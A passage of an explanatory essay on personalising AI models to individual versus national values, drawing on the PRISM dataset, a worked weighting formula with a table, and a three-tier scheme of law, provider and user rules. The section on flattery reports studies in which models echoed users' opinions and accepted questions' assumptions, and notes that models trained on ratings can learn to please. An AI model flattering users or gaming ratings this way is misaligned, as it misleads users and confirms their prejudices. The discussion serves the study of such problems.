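PRISM, the dataset from which Zhong and colleagues took real conversations, records what people want from a chatbot as well as what they value. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking people born in 75 countries. The participants described their values and how they wanted an AI to behave, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models on topics they chose. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

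The researchers looked at clusters of matching questions and found that participants still preferred different answers. In one cluster, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked, in nearly the same words, whether God exists.

No model pleased a majority. In the American sample, the most popular model would win only 45% of the time against three others picked at random. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone in a population. The 45% figure probably overstates how much people's values differ, since some choices were between nearly equal answers and a participant might have chosen differently the next day.

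The participants also disagreed about whether an AI should reflect values at all. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 on average, with fairly little variation. Value alignment averaged 54, and the ratings varied widely. Matching every user's values would therefore give some people something they don't consider important.

### The country as a first guess

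Someone who opens a chatbot for the first time has told it nothing. Designers of recommender systems call this the cold start problem, and one remedy that Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, mention is to begin with what similar users want. The weighting method that combined a cultural zone's average with a small national survey also works for one person and her country:

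estimate = w · average of her own answers + (1 − w) · her country's average

w = n ÷ (n + σ²/τ²)

Here n is the number of relevant answers she has given, σ² is the noise in a single answer, and τ² is the variance of people around their country's average. Her answers get less weight when they are noisy and more weight when people in her country differ widely.

In the made-up questionnaire on respect for authority, one country averaged about 46. Suppose a woman there gives answers that average 60, and σ²/τ² is 2. Her own answers then get a weight of 0.33 after one answer, 0.67 after four and 0.91 after twenty, so the estimate for her rises from 50.7 to 55.3 to 58.7.

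Knowing the user's country becomes less useful just as quickly. The questionnaire had a total variance of 100, of which 85 was within countries, so σ² is 170 when the ratio is 2. The table compares the typical error for a developer who starts from the user's country with the error for one who starts from the world average.

| Answers from the user | Weight on her answers, starting from her country | Typical error, starting from her country | Typical error, starting from the world average |
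|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

One clear statement can carry as much weight as many vague hints. If the widow says outright that she wants to remarry regardless of what her church teaches, the noise is small. With σ²/τ² at 0.1, that statement gets a weight of 0.91, as much as twenty answers in the table. But n counts only answers that bear on the question. An engineer in Amman who has asked for help with code a hundred times has revealed nothing about his views on marriage, so on that topic the model is still at the first row of the table.

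The experiments are broadly consistent with this. Jiang and colleagues found that once GPT-4o had 50 or more of a person's answers, adding demographic facts made no significant difference. Sorensen and colleagues found that a profile combined with demographic facts generally predicted best, as expected if the profile leaves some uncertainty that group information can reduce.

A developer would do better to base a first guess about a user on survey data than on a model's output about the country. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the country, age group, sex, education and type of settlement of World Values Survey respondents. When the models had to give a single answer, they matched the respondent's actual answer 17% to 25% of the time. The most common answer among real people with similar traits matched 38.8% of the time.

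The models also gave group labels too much weight. In a parallel test on Americans, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. Chen and colleagues report that the models exaggerated the effect of country too, but that result is less certain. The sample had only about 90 people per question from 63 countries, and groups that small can make differences look larger than they are.

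Users' demographic information may not be worth collecting. *Necessary for What?* (2026) tested 14 models and found that a person's demographic record did little to improve predictions of that person's answers. For estimates of a whole population's answers, the open-weight models kept most of the benefit of real records when given census data or an invented person instead. A company could therefore start from public statistics without asking each user for their ethnicity or income.

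### Can values belong to one person?

Akaliyski and colleagues hold that culture is collective by definition, and a critic could add that nobody has values alone. Social scientists have long had a similar dispute over methodological individualism, the principle that social life should be explained by what individuals think and do. Max Weber defended a version of it, arguing that only individuals, not states or classes, act with a meaning in mind. Steven Lukes objected in the 1960s that descriptions of individuals already presuppose society. Without elections, banks and churches, nobody could vote, cash a cheque or want a church wedding.

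A developer can decide whether a model should follow an individual's judgement without settling this dispute, which is about what explains people's values. The widow learned her religion from other people, as she did her language, but her beliefs are now her own and she can revise them. Her compatriots don't get a say in whether she remarries just because her country influenced her values.

The objection is stronger for values that people can only practise together. The Chinese student in Berlin who wants to mourn her grandmother as her family does needs a model that knows those customs, which her own past answers may not mention. Kirk and colleagues themselves describe values as relational and inseparable from a person's community. Matching individuals therefore still requires accurate knowledge of groups, because the student chooses which customs matter to her but doesn't invent them.

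People can also learn to want too little. A wife who has always been told that she must obey her husband may ask a chatbot how to obey him better, and a model that matches her values will help her. But a model that matched her community's values would probably do the same, since her community may have taught her to obey. This problem is a reason to limit every kind of matching, and it doesn't favour groups over individuals.

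### When matching becomes flattery

A model that learns what a user believes can win her approval by agreeing with her. Kirk and colleagues cite early evidence of this in *Personalisation within bounds*. One study found that larger models with more training on human feedback repeated users' opinions back to them. Another found that WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web to answer questions, mostly accepted the assumptions in a question. These results predate current models, so they are better evidence that the problem can arise than of how serious it is now. Kirk and colleagues fear that millions of personalised models could confirm their users' prejudices and divide societies further. A model aligned with a whole nation would at least expose each user to what others in that nation think.

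The best reply is that an AI can match someone's values without agreeing with them about facts. Suppose a mother who wants to make her own medical decisions asks whether a vaccine works. A model can respect her wish to decide and address the risks that worry her most, while giving her the same evidence it would give anyone else. Some people also want an AI to stay neutral rather than agree with them, as the public constitution for Anthropic's model showed.

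This distinction is harder to maintain when developers train a model on a user's ratings, because the model could learn to please her without learning what she cares about. In PRISM, participants gave higher scores to longer answers and to answers that ended with a question, and lower scores to refusals. These and a few similar features have little to do with anyone's values, though they explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

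Asking people what they value avoids only some of this. The preferences that PRISM participants stated beforehand were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing an answer. A developer can't tell from this mismatch whether a user's general principles or her choice in the moment better represents her. Letting her read and correct a profile would at least let her say which does.

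### Decisions with one outcome

Some decisions can't vary by user. Two members of an online forum can set different filters for what they see, but the forum either hosts a post or removes it. Many rules that protect other people can't vary by user either. If a man asks a model to write threats to his neighbour, matching his preferences would help him harm her.

Kirk and colleagues note that irreconcilable preferences matter more when an AI is aligned to a group than to an individual. Matching the AI to each user therefore removes some conflicts, because different users can get different answers. For the conflicts that remain, someone must decide who has a say and how to combine their views.

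PRISM shows how much that choice can matter. In one experiment, random samples of Americans chose a single model for everyone, the one they rated highest on average. Models chosen by samples of 100 white people tended to get higher ratings from the whole population than models chosen by representative samples, but non-white Americans were worse off with those models. A good average is therefore not enough to make the process fair.

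Data about individuals are still useful for these decisions, because they show who disagrees with whom. Sorensen and colleagues used 100 value profiles at a time to simulate a population, and predicted which items real raters would disagree about. The predictions were better than chance for moral judgements and hate speech, but they explained less than a fifth of the variation in agreement. A forum could use a better version of this method to find the posts its members need to discuss, but the forum would still need a vote, or someone with authority, to set the rule.

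### Law, provider and user

In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk and colleagues propose dividing that authority by placing the rules for a personalised model in three tiers, where no tier can override the one above it.

| Tier | Where the rules come from | Who applies them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: fixed restrictions | National or supranational law | The company that provides the model | No threats of violence or terrorist material |
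| Two: optional restrictions and requirements | The values and preferences of the organisations that provide the model or the application | Those organisations | Present several views on whether cannabis should be legal |
| Three: tailored requirements | The user | The model, within the limits of the first two tiers | Answer bluntly, or from a particular religious outlook |

The widow could use the third tier to tell a model to give her own judgement more weight than her church's, but not to get instructions for making a bomb if the first tier forbids them. If her provider requires balance on contested questions, the model may still have to mention what her church teaches.

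The proposal uses several units at once. The state makes the laws but isn't treated as representing its people's values, companies set the terms of their products, and individuals set their own preferences. When the Chinese student moved from Shanghai to Berlin, the laws in her first tier changed, but she could keep the preferences in her third.

Communities have no tier of their own, but they could set rules through the second tier by providing an application. Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that built its own speech recognition system, could do this. A community without the money or skills to build an application would depend on the choices of companies, whose restrictions apply to everyone who builds on their models.

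The proposal is weak on where to draw the line between the tiers. Kirk and colleagues exclude already illegal content, such as terrorist material, but leave open which principles should decide what else belongs in each tier. They suggest, for example, that models might express different political views, but only within the limits of liberal democratic values. China's government would draw the line elsewhere, and its rules on core socialist values could fill the first tier with matters that another country leaves to users. Models could then match individual users only on questions that the state doesn't care about.

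Enforcement is uncertain too. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can run an open-weight model without the provider's restrictions, so the upper tiers bind only the companies and users that a government can reach. Where they do bind, a user has to work with other people who live under a bad law to change it, because she can't escape it by editing her profile.
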